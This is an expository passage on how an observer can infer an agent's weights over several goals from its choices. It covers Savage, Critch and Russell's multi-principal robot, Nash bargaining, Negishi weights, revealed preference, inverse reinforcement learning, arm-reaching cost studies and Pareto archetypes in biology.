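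This problem also affects Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty. The theory yields exactly one set of probabilities for an agent that meets its conditions, but Baccelli explains that this uniqueness depends on assuming that a payoff has the same value in every state. Savage's conditions on choices don't guarantee this, since the agent with state-dependent values also satisfies all of them.

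One remedy, proposed by Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, is to add the agent's preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities and require these to be consistent with its actual preferences. Suppose the fan tells us which bets he would take if a win had a known chance of one half. We then learn what money is worth to him after a win and after a loss, and can work out what chance he actually gives his team. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the choice of hypothetical probabilities is arbitrary and that the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. It argues that another system, by Karni and Schmeidler, does guarantee one.

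Other economists look for agents that can influence which state occurs. If the fan could pay for better training, the amount he would pay for a slightly higher chance of winning would show how much better off a win would make him. Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, choices can also reveal the beliefs of an agent who has no such influence, if the agent departs from expected utility theory. According to him, the usual view is that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has such influence. All these remedies need many choices or answers to hypothetical questions, so an observer with a single outcome has to find out about the agent's beliefs in some other way.

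### An agent that serves people who disagree

Beliefs cause a different difficulty when an agent acts for several people. If those people agree about the probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights are not enough when the people disagree about the probabilities.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on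 the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out a plan that is this good for both. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake in half, and above 2/3, it gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between giving Bob the whole cake and cutting it in half, so it could choose based on the colour, but Alice would still expect at most 20. The same holds for Bob at 2/3.

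Critch and Russell then prove what the robot has to do instead. Before it observes anything, a plan is undominated for Alice and Bob if and only if it maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights. Here U₁ is Alice's utility and E₁ is an average taken with her probabilities, and U₂ and E₂ are the same for Bob. (The robot may choose between plans at random, so the set of expected utilities has no dents.) Each average adds up what happens after every possible observation o, multiplied by that person's probability of o. The part of the plan that deals with o should therefore maximise

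w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility Alice expects once the robot has observed o. The new weights are the old ones multiplied by the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to what actually happened. The person who predicted better gains influence. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), contains a version of the same result.

Suppose Alice wants A, Bob wants B, and an agent chooses one of the five worlds for them. They agree on equal weights. The agent will learn who won an election before it chooses. Alice thinks a certain candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning, while Bob thinks the chance is 0.3.

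| Election result | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Weights afterwards (A to B) | World chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The candidate wins | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3:1 | P |
| The candidate loses | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1:7 | Q |

With equal weights and no disagreement, the agent would have brought about R, but under this deal it never does. Alice expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 points of A from the deal, compared with 7 from R, and Bob expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 points of B, compared with 6 from R, so both are willing to sign.

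If the candidate wins, an observer sees P and infers that A has at least two thirds of the weight. This is correct for the weights when the agent acts, but not for the weights Alice and Bob originally agreed on. On the quarter circle, the agent would pick (9.5, 3.2), and the observer would infer a ratio of exactly 3:1, although the original ratio was 1:1. An observer who knows the two predictions can correct for them by dividing the later ratio by 3. The agent picks P only if the later ratio is at least 2:1, so the original ratio was at least 2:3, which means a weight of at least 0.4 on A.

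Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. One principal (a person the agent serves) wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves fail. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move slightly raised the first principal's relative weight. By the theorem, eight in a row multiply that weight by about six, and after eight the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves can fail, the same agent's first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

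An observer who saw only where the agent ended up would have thought that it served one principal. The observer could learn more from the path, because a change of direction halfway suggests that the weights changed. Desai and colleagues also simulated the reward that the losing principal would expect at each step. When moves always succeeded, this expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The researchers recognise that a principal in that position may want to end the cooperation.

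The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Many people would revise a 90% estimate on hearing that someone equally well informed thinks the opposite. It is also debatable whether the parties should want such a plan, since they both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour of the cake, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. In the five-world example, P and Q are worth 10 points in total and R is worth 13. The theorem describes what people with fixed disagreements would agree to, and an outside adviser who doesn't share their confidence may still recommend R. Critch and Russell's motive is the hope that countries will be more willing to share a powerful AI system, rather than race to build rival ones, if each expects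 to do well from sharing.

A single agent with two goals has only one set of beliefs, so its weights don't shift in this way.

### Two people who bargain

In the table at the start of this section, Alice and Bob choose the world with the greatest product of scores. The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule in 1950. He assumed that two people can agree on any outcome, or on a lottery between outcomes, and that they get a known result if they don't agree. He then set four conditions on the outcome they reach:

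1. The outcome is undominated.
2. If their situations are exactly alike, they do equally well.
3. Changing the unit or the zero point of either person's utility scale makes no difference.
4. Removing outcomes that they would not have agreed on makes no difference.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over what each would get without an agreement.

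The five worlds illustrate the proof. The third condition allows us to divide Alice's scores by 7 and Bob's by 6. R then becomes (1, 1), with a total of 2, and the totals of the other worlds are all below 1.7. If Alice and Bob could have any pair of non-negative scores that adds up to 2 or less, their situations would be exactly alike, so by the first two conditions they would agree on (1, 1). The five worlds and the lotteries between them offer only some of these pairs, but (1, 1) is still among them. By the fourth condition, Alice and Bob still agree on it, so they choose R.

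The fourth condition is the most controversial. Removing Q takes away the best result Bob could have hoped for, and it isn't obvious that his bargaining position should stay the same.

In the proof, R has the highest total after the rescaling, so in the original units it maximises a weighted sum with weights of 1/7 on A and 1/6 on B. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.46 and 0.54. The weights differ only because Alice gained seven points and Bob six. Nash's rule treats Alice and Bob alike, and nobody involved cares about both goals. An observer who inferred exactly these weights might still wrongly conclude that somebody cared slightly more about B.

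A single agent that values worlds by the product of their scores would also choose R, so an observer can't tell from R how many agents chose it.

A bargain depends on what the parties can get without an agreement as well as on what they want. Suppose Bob can get 5 points of B on his own and Alice still gets nothing. His gain from R is now only 1, so the product for R is 7 × 1 = 7. The product for S is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, so they settle on S, although their goals and the five worlds haven't changed. If they can also use lotteries, they do better by bringing about R with probability 5/8 and Q otherwise. This raises Alice's expected points from 3 to 4.4 and leaves Bob's at 7.5. S therefore fits a bargain of this kind only if lotteries aren't available.

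### Weights in a market

Buyers and sellers in a competitive market don't have to agree on an overall outcome. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that the outcome still maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, provided that each extra unit of a good is worth less to a person than the last. He used this to prove that a market equilibrium exists.

The weights come from what an extra euro is worth to each person. Each person divides their spending so that the last euro brings them the same utility whatever they spend it on. If that utility is μ, the person's weight is 1/μ. An extra euro's worth of any good then adds 1/μ × μ = 1 to the weighted sum, whoever gets it. Moving a small amount between people therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and moving a larger amount lowers it, because the goods become less valuable to the receiver and more valuable to the giver.

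Suppose Alice spends €90 and Bob €10, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their spending. The last euro is worth about 1/90 to Alice and 1/10 to Bob, so their *Negishi weights* are 90 and 10. A planner who used these weights to divide €100 would give Alice €90 and Bob €10, as the market did.

The weights depend on who owned what before trading began, so they don't show that anyone considers Alice nine times as important as Bob. If the two had started with equal wealth and the same tastes, their weights would have been equal. The weights also cancel out Bob's greater need for the next euro, which many people would consider morally important. Some economic models of climate change nevertheless use Negishi weights, which keep large transfers from rich regions to poor ones out of the model's optimal policy. This makes sense for predicting what markets will do, but using the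 weights to recommend policy means taking the existing distribution of wealth for granted.

### Households

Economists long treated a household as one person with one value function. In the *collective model*, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, each member has their own preferences. The model doesn't specify how members bargain and assumes only that the household is efficient, meaning that no available alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. If the members' possible utilities form a convex set (one without dents), the household maximises a weighted sum of those utilities, but the weights may change with prices, wages, or who earns the money.

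If household members consume everything separately and don't care what the others consume, an efficient household acts as if it divided its budget and let each member spend a share. Chiappori showed in 1992 that an observer who knows how much each member works at different wages can infer how these shares change, but not how large they are.

A model with changing weights may seem able to explain any behaviour, but some purchases do contradict it. Suppose a couple spends €3 a month on drinks, and always on the most expensive one:

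| Month | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of juice | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | €3 | €1 | €1 | One tea |
| February | €1 | €3 | €1 | One coffee |
| March | €1 | €1 | €3 | One juice |

January and February are enough to rule out a single person with fixed tastes. In January, buying the coffee would have left €2 to spare, so such a person must prefer the tea. By the same reasoning, at February's prices they must prefer the coffee.

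Ruling out a couple takes all three months. In January, the couple could have bought a coffee and a juice for €2. That is everything they had in February and March together, with €1 left over. Suppose that each of them had been at least as well off in one of the other months as in January. Buying the coffee and the juice would then have made neither of them worse off, and they could have used the remaining euro to make somebody better off. An efficient couple wouldn't miss this, so for at least one of them January was better than both other months. The same argument applies to February and to March. But three months can't each be the best month for one of two people. (The argument assumes that their tastes don't change, and that neither is worse off for having more or because the other has more.)

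Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen proved in 2007 that contradicting the collective model for two people takes at least three observations and three goods, so this is the smallest case that can do it. With two goods, the model allows any purchases that use the whole budget, because one member may want only tea and the other only coffee. With two observations, each member may have decided everything in one of the months. A household of three could have made all the purchases in the table if one member wanted only tea, another only coffee and another only juice, and each was in charge for one month.

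## Narrowing the weights with further observations

The couple's purchases ruled out a single person with fixed tastes only because prices changed from month to month. Similarly, an observer learns more about an agent's weights only when the agent's options change. If the agent picks R again from the same five worlds, the observer still knows only that its weight on A is between 4/11 and 2/3, but a choice from a different set of worlds gives new inequalities that the weights must satisfy.

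Suppose the observer next offers a choice between (8, 3) and (4, 6). With a weight of w on A, these are worth 3 + 5w and 6 − 2w, which are equal when w is 3/7.

| Choice | Weight on A | Share of the earlier range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 3) | 3/7 to 2/3 | 79% |
| (4, 6) | 4/11 to 3/7 | 21% |

The observer learns more if the agent picks (4, 6), but that choice is less likely if all the weights in the range are equally probable. The observer learns nothing from some menus. For example, (8, 3) scores higher than (4, 4) at every weight above 1/5, so an observer who has seen R already knows the agent will choose it.

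### Choosing the question

To halve the range whatever the answer, the observer needs two worlds that tie at the range's midpoint, 17/33 (about 0.52). Two worlds tie at a weight of m when one offers 1 − m more points of A and the other offers m more points of B, or the same multiple of both amounts. For 17/33 the ratio is 16 to 17, so (6.6, 5) and (5, 6.7) work. Five such questions, each based on the previous answer, narrow the range to less than 0.01.

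One choice from a larger menu can narrow the weight further. If the agent chooses from the quarter circle, a single choice gives its exact weight, but only if the agent chooses very precisely. Near equal weights, changing the weight by 0.01 moves the best choice by only 0.2, and an agent that kept its old choice would lose about 0.001 points.

The halving question has a similar weakness, because it asks the agent to choose between worlds it values almost equally. A noisily rational agent with a precision of 1 and a weight of 0.55 on A picks (6.6, 5) over (5, 6.7) only 53% of the time. If the observer can make the differences on both goals ten times as large, this rises to 76%.

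Repetition does help with such an agent, because the frequency of each choice shows how close the two values are. If the agent picks R over P 60% of the time and its precision is 1, R is worth ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points more than P, which gives a weight of 0.62. If the precision is 2, the weight is 0.64.

More goals require more questions. With n goals there are n − 1 independent weights, so halving the range of each one cuts the volume of the weight set by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the worst case, a question with two possible answers removes at most half of the remaining volume. Guaranteeing that every range is halved therefore takes at least nine questions with ten goals, compared with one question with two goals.

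This growth is manageable if the observer can construct worlds that differ on only two goals. Starting with no information, the observer can find the weight of one goal relative to another to within 0.01 by asking seven questions, each of which halves the range of possible weights. Comparing one goal with each of nine others takes 63 questions. But real options rarely differ on only two goals, and the observer has to spread the questions over all the goals, because questions about A and B reveal nothing about C.

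### Learning from corrections

Often the observer can't choose the menus. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks, each time doing what it thinks she would do. If another choice would have been better by her standards, she is "surprised" and shows the agent what she would have done. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low.

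Suppose the person's weight on A is 0.4. The agent has seen her choose R and acts as if the weight were 0.52, the midpoint of the remaining range. Given a choice between (8, 3) and (4, 6), it picks (8, 3), which is worth 5 to her. She corrects it by choosing (4, 6), which is worth 5.2, and the range of possible weights shrinks to between 4/11 and 3/7.

With two goals, an agent that always acts on the midpoint of its range of possible weights at least halves that range each time a correction surprises it, because the correction rules out the midpoint and everything on one side of it. After five such corrections, the range is narrower than 0.01. If scores run from 0 to 10, a wrong choice then loses her at most 0.2 points.

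The agent may never learn the exact weight, but it doesn't need to if the weights it can't rule out lead to nearly the same choices. Amin and colleagues present their approach partly as a response to the problem that behaviour in one task doesn't determine a reward function. The approach seems sensible for a helper, but an observer who wants to know what someone cares about still won't learn how that person weighs goals the tasks never required them to trade off.

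### When no weights fit every choice

Suppose an agent picks (4, 6) over (2, 9), giving up three points of B for two of A. Its weight on A must be at least 3/5. It then picks (6, 4) over (9, 2), giving up three points of A for two of B, so its weight on A must be at most 2/5.

One of the choices may have been a mistake, or the agent may have changed its priorities between them. The observer can check by offering both menus again. A careless choice will probably not recur, and an agent that has changed its priorities will choose differently from the earlier menu.

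If the agent repeats both choices, it may prefer balanced scores. The product of the scores is 24 for each world it picked and 18 for each world it rejected, so an agent that maximises the product would make both choices, as would one that follows the worst-shortfall rule with equal weights. An empty weight set shows that at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong, but the error could be in the weighted sum, the list of goals, the list of options, or the belief that the agent chooses well and has stable priorities.

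The observer could also explain the choices by adding a third goal. The observer can test this explanation by using it to predict what the agent will choose from further menus, and drop the new goal if the predictions fail.

### Separating a weight from a rule, a belief or a bargain

Suitable changes to the menu distinguish the four earlier explanations of R: two equally weighted goals, A as the only goal with a required minimum of 6 on B, one goal with uncertainty about the state, and a bargain between Alice and Bob.

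| Change | Two goals | Rule on B | Unsure of the state | Alice and Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add (9, 5.5) | Takes it | Stays at R | Takes it | Take it |
| Offer to reveal the state first, for a fee of 1 point | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Refuse |
| Give Bob 5 points of B if they don't agree | Stays at R | Stays at R | Stays at R | Move to S |

The world (9, 5.5) adds two points of A and loses half a point of B. Any agent that trades the goals off at a moderate rate would accept it, but the agent with the rule can't, because 5.5 is below its minimum for B. That agent also ignores any B above its minimum, so it would refuse (6.9, 10), which the other three would accept.

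An agent that is unsure of the state benefits from learning it before choosing, because it can then pick P in one state and Q in the other and get 10 either way, compared with an expected 6.5 from R. It would therefore give up as many as 3.5 points to find out. The doctor with three drugs would likewise order a test, if there were one, to learn which drug was the cure. An agent that wants both A and B gains nothing from learning the state.

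Bob's fallback matters only in a bargain. For a single agent, (0, 5) is just another world, and R dominates it. When Alice and Bob bargain, they switch to S because of the fallback, as before, unless they can use lotteries.

### Revealed preference

Economists can test whether any value function at all fits a series of choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy rather than by a utility that nobody can observe. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, the first is *directly revealed preferred* to the second. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) defines a purchase x at prices p as directly revealed preferred to y if p·y ≤ p·x, where p·x is the cost of x.

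A single purchase can't fail the test if the buyer spends her whole budget. Suppose her value function is a weighted sum with the prices as weights. The value of a bundle is then its cost, and no affordable bundle costs more than the budget, so whatever she bought was among the best.

Two purchases can already conflict. Suppose an agent has €10 to spend on A and B each time:

| Price of A | Price of B | Purchase (A, B) | Cost | Cost of the other purchase |
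| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €1 | €2 | (2, 4) | €10 | €8 |
| €2 | €1 | (4, 2) | €10 | €8 |

Each time, the other bundle would have left €2 unspent. If more is better, the agent must therefore prefer each bundle to the other, as with the tea and the coffee, and no value function can represent those preferences.

A longer series of purchases can contain longer loops, in which the agent reveals a preference for x over y, y over z, and z over x. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids every loop in which at least one of the rejected bundles was cheaper than the one bought. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases fit a value function that increases with every good if and only if they satisfy this axiom. The function can then also be continuous and concave, which means it has no increasing returns. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls it remarkable that such a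 weak condition guarantees a function with such strong properties.

Afriat's proof constructs the function. For each purchase xₜ at prices pₜ, we look for a value Uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains that the economist Hal Varian interpreted λₜ as the value of an extra euro at purchase t. The value of any bundle x is then the minimum of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all purchases t.

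For example, suppose the agent had instead bought (6, 2) when A cost €1 and B cost €2, and (2, 6) when the prices were reversed. Each bundle would have cost €14 at the other prices, so the two purchases don't conflict. With both values set to 10 and both λs set to 1, the function is the smaller of A + 2B and 2A + B. This equals A + B plus the smaller of the two scores, an earlier example of a value function that no sum can represent. But a sum fits these two purchases too, since A^0.37 + B^0.37 is also greatest at both. A weighted sum of the scores themselves doesn't fit, because B would have to be worth twice as much as A in one case and half as much in the other.

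Passing Afriat's test shows that the agent may be maximising some function, but does not identify which one. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many functions can fit the same finite data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that any transformation of the true function that keeps the order of the bundles would fit equally well.

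Passing the test also means little unless the budgets cross. If everything affordable at one set of prices is also affordable at the other, with money to spare, the agent's two purchases can't conflict, whatever they are.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly a set of purchases fails the test. To compute it, we count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of the money spent. The index is the largest e for which the loops disappear. In the table, the rejected bundles cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. An agent that tolerates wasting a fifth of its money could have made both purchases.

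### Many people with the same goals

Observers often have one choice from each of many people rather than many choices from one person. Dong and Zeng developed a method for cases where people share the same goals but weigh them differently, and the observer knows neither the weights nor the exact form of the goals.

1. Choose many sets of weights, spread evenly over all the possibilities.
2. Guess the unknown parts of the goals.
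3. Compute the best world for each set of weights.
4. Match each observed choice to the nearest of these worlds.
5. Adjust the guess to bring the worlds closer to the choices matched with them, and repeat from step 3 until the matches stop changing.

The method estimates the goals and gives each person the weights of the nearest world. If the goals are strongly convex (each is a cost that curves upwards everywhere), the best estimate eventually predicts new choices as well as any goals of the assumed form could, even when the observations are noisy.

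Dong and Zeng prove that the estimate approaches the true goals if the observations contain no noise and the problem is *identifiable*, which means that no other goals under consideration have a frontier that contains the true goals' frontier. For the estimated weights to approach the true weights, different weights must also lead to different best worlds. This is true of the quarter circle but not of the five worlds.

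Sometimes no amount of data can identify an agent's weights. In one of Dong and Zeng's examples, two pairs of goals have the same frontier. One goal is the same in both pairs, apart from its unit. The other goal in one pair is, in effect, a 5:1 mixture of the two goals in the other pair. A choice that implies a weight of 0.5 under one pair implies 0.6 under the other.

The same thing can happen with A and B. Let C be a goal whose score is (5A + B)/6. An agent with weights of 0.6 on C and 0.4 on B values every world at ½A + ½B, just as an agent that weights A and B equally does, so no menu can distinguish the two agents. Whether we call C a goal or a mixture of goals depends on the list we started with.

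Dong and Zeng's experiment with three goals had this problem. The simulated people wanted as much as possible of three quantities, subject to two limits. The method found the right frontier, but the goals it returned were mixtures of the true ones. One weighted the three quantities 0.23, 0.16 and 0.61. Even when the researchers supplied two of the true goals, the method returned weights of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.85 for the third, instead of 0, 0 and 1.

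To detect such cases, Dong and Zeng search for the most distant set of goals that would keep the estimated frontier intact. If they find one, the observer needs more data, information about some people's weights, or independent knowledge of the goals.

### Demonstrators with different weights

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that the goals are known and that each demonstrator's weights are a noisy copy of one underlying set. An observer who wants to act well by the underlying weights can look for behaviour whose average scores match the demonstrators'. With enough demonstrators, this does about as well as copying one of them at random.

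That may not be very good. In a longer version of the paper, Noothigattu and colleagues show that, when the noise is normally distributed, the loss compared with the best behaviour is at most proportional to the size of the noise times the number of goals. In the worst case, no method can do better than copying a random demonstrator, even with infinite data. They construct a choice among three options in which two sets of underlying weights have different best options, yet both lead a third of the people to each option.

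When the data do determine the best option, an observer can sometimes find it even though few people choose it. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 500 people choosing among options with scores of (1, 1), (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2), where δ is a positive number. The underlying weights were equal, so the compromise (1, 1) was best. But a person with two positive weights picks the compromise only if neither weight is more than 1 + δ times the other, so when δ is small, most people pick one of the other two options.

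Choosing the most popular option found the compromise reliably only when δ was above about 1. Noothigattu and colleagues instead looked for the underlying weights that would best reproduce the observed split. Their method found the compromise every time at much smaller values of δ, though not when δ was almost zero. It has to assume how the noise is distributed, because otherwise the observer couldn't tell a population of noisy compromisers from one divided into two camps.

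In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) assume that people fall into a fixed number of types, each with its own weights, and that everyone obeys the same prohibitions. Their method estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, updates the types' weights, and then adds prohibitions that make the observed behaviour more probable.

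The test used a six-by-six grid with 20 simulated paths. Half the paths came from a type that liked walking on grass and half from one that liked rocks, but the paths weren't labeled by type. Neither type could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that no path had crossed. An unvisited square is weak evidence of a prohibition unless crossing it would have served some agent's goals. Similarly, the offer of (9, 5.5) was informative because an agent without the rule would have wanted it.

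### Comparisons with a fourth answer

An observer who can ask questions can also let people decline to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) show a person two courses of action and let them answer that the first is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. They treat "incomparable" as a sign that the goals conflict.

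In the model, the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Let s be the sum of the differences between the two options over all the goals, and let D be the square root of the sum of the squared deviations of those differences from their average. D measures how much the differences vary from goal to goal.

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| First is better | s/2 |
| Second is better | −s/2 |
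| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γD + β |

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. The model assumes that the observer knows how many goals there are and which features of the options those goals depend on.

With enough varied comparisons, the observer can always recover the sum of the goals. The separate goals are harder to recover because the answers depend only on s and D. With two goals, the differences (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same s and D, and no other differences share those values. The observer can therefore identify the two goals but can't tell which is which. The strength of their conflict also remains unknown, because a larger D with a smaller γ gives the same answers.

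With three goals, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and the same spread. A person with goals A, B and C therefore gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, as one whose goals are (2A + 2B − C)/3, (2B + 2C − A)/3 and (2C + 2A − B)/3. There are infinitely many such sets of goals.

These ambiguities affect how the observer can safely use the estimated goals. For two goals, Drago and colleagues prove that any behaviour that is best for some positive weights on the estimated goals is also undominated for the true ones. For three goals, they can guarantee this only when the weights are close to equal. Further from equal weights, the behaviour is only approximately undominated. For more than three goals, they write that the identifiability properties "become vacuous", although the sum of the goals can still be recovered. They suspect that four possible answers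 carry too little information to identify many goals under any model.

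## Three tests on real data: arm movements, animal bodies and taxes

In the five-world example, the observer knows the agent's options, their scores and the rule for combining them. Researchers who study real outcomes have to guess at least one of these. They have tried to recover mixtures of goals from people's arm movements, animals' body shapes and tax schedules, as well as from the radiotherapy plans.

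### Reaching for a bar

Someone reaching for a cup can bend the shoulder and elbow in infinitely many ways, yet different people's reaches look much alike. A common explanation is that the nervous system picks the movement that minimizes some quantity. Researchers have proposed many such quantities, but several of them predict almost the same path for a reach from one point to another. Such a reach is therefore weak evidence about which one the nervous system minimizes, just as an agent's choice from a menu is weak evidence about its weights when many different sets of weights would pick the same world.

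Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, made the menu more informative by leaving the end point open. Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, closed their eyes and quickly touched it at whatever height they liked. Small sticks kept the wrist straight, so only the shoulder and elbow could bend. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000. The proposed costs predict clearly different paths and end points in this task.

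The researchers took eight costs from earlier work:

| Cost | What it penalises |
| --- | --- |
| Hand jerk | Abrupt changes in the hand's acceleration |
| Angle jerk | Abrupt changes in the joints' acceleration |
| Angle acceleration | Fast changes in the joints' speed |
| Torque | Large turning forces at the joints |
| Torque change | Fast changes in those forces |
| Geodesic | Long routes through the possible arm positions, with distance based on kinetic energy |
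| Energy | Mechanical work done at the joints |
| Effort | Strong commands from the motor neurons |

A movement's total cost is a weighted sum of the eight, and the method looks for the weights that best reproduce one person's reaches.

1. Guess the weights.
2. Compute the movement with the lowest total cost from each of the five postures.
3. Measure how far the computed paths are from the person's average paths.
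4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the paths stop getting closer.

Because step 3 compares paths, shrinking all the weights together does not improve the fit. The method therefore avoids the bias towards zero that distorted some of the inferred weights for radiotherapy plans. It can still stop at weights that no small change improves, so Berret and colleagues ran it from several starting guesses.

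On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness (angle acceleration and angle jerk together) about 35%. Effort and torque change contributed almost nothing. These are shares of the cost, not weights, which depend on the units. For one typical participant, the geodesic cost had a sizeable weight but accounted for less than 1% of the total.

### More weights, better fit

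A mixture can match any single cost by setting the other weights to zero. So the best mixture always fits the same data at least as well as the best single cost, even if people minimise only one. Here the method could adjust seven ratios between weights to match five average paths per person, so a good fit is weak evidence that people minimise a mixture.

Berret and colleagues saw this problem and also tested a simpler mixture of only energy and angle acceleration, in a fixed 10:1 ratio for every person and posture. They then simulated all 2,000 reaches under each of the eight single costs for comparison. The fixed mixture's paths were still the closest to the real ones, even though it had nothing left to adjust.

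This removes most of the mixture's advantage but not all of it, because the researchers chose the two ingredients and their ratio after seeing the same reaches. Choosing them from ten people's reaches and then predicting the other ten people's reaches would have been a stricter test.

The mixture also didn't win on every measure.

| Feature of the reach | Joint smoothness alone | Energy alone | Fixed mixture |
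| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in the end point | About 5 cm | About 11 cm | About 8 cm |
| Path from two of the postures | Curves well below a straight line | Curves too far above it | Curves slightly above it, like most people's |
| Shoulder and elbow | Always move in step | One joint stays still from two of the postures | Close to what people did |

Smoothness alone gave the best predictions of where people touched the bar. But from two starting postures, it predicted a path with the wrong curve. Energy alone predicted the right curve but exaggerated it. People's paths fell between the two predictions, as a compromise would, and this is better evidence for a mixture than the overall fit.

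The average path would also have fallen between the two extremes if half the participants had minimised energy and the other half had maximised smoothness, with no one compromising. Fitting each person separately guards against this mistake, and a mix of the two goals clearly fitted 15 of the 20. A person could still have switched between two plans from one reach to the next, as an agent using a lottery might, but most people kept to a small part of the bar. Only two spread their reaches widely along it. For those two, the fitted weight on energy was zero and the errors were more than 6 cm, compared with an average of 3.6 cm for all participants.

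The exact weights remain uncertain. From each posture, a stretch of the bar had costs within 10% of the minimum, so a person could miss the best point by some distance and raise the cost only slightly. Berret and colleagues also admit that a theory in which the brain mixes costs differently for each task "could be unfalsifiable". They suggest limiting the theory by treating energy and smoothness as concerns that persist across tasks, while goals such as accuracy depend on the task. Researchers could test this by checking whether energy and smoothness still matter in tasks with strict instructions or rewards.

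Later evidence supports mixtures less clearly. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016) compared a fitted mixture of three costs with each cost alone. The mixture missed the real hand positions by 5.5 cm on average, and the best single cost, which was based on the motion alone, missed them by 6.2 cm. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the mixture should fit slightly better anyway, because it can put all its weight on the best cost. The other two costs missed by 11.4 and 15.5 cm. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* (2018) notes that later studies suggest a weighted combination, but that it is still unclear which variables the brain optimises.

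### Bodies that serve several tasks

A compromise between goals can also arise without an agent. A finch needs a beak that can crush seeds and reach nectar, and no beak is best at both. Birds whose beaks are worse at both tasks than other birds' beaks leave fewer descendants, and over many generations those beaks disappear. Performance at each task corresponds to a goal's score, and fitness (roughly, how many descendants an animal leaves) corresponds to the value function. The weights depend on the habitat. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* (2015) explains that where one task matters most, the best body is close to the best one for that task, and where all tasks matter equally, it is near the middle of the frontier.

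Biologists usually know what animals' bodies are like but not which tasks shaped them. In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2012) proposed a way to infer the tasks from the bodies. They treat each body as a point whose coordinates are its measurements, such as beak length and depth. Each task has one best point, called the *archetype*, and performance at the task falls with distance from it.

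With two tasks, the undominated bodies lie on the straight line between the two archetypes, as in the earlier example of an agent that wants to be close to two points. Any body off the line is farther from both archetypes than the nearest point on the line is. With three tasks, the undominated bodies fill a triangle with an archetype at each corner, and with four they fill a tetrahedron. Specialists are near the corners, and generalists are further inside the shape.

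The general argument uses calculus. Let v₁, …, vₖ be the archetypes for k tasks. At the body v with the highest fitness, no small change is an improvement, and solving that condition for v gives

v = θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θₖvₖ

where the numbers θ₁, …, θₖ are not negative and add up to 1. Each θᵢ is proportional to the product of two quantities: how much fitness rises with performance at task i, and how fast that performance falls with distance from the archetype. Fitness doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the performances. It only has to rise with each of them.

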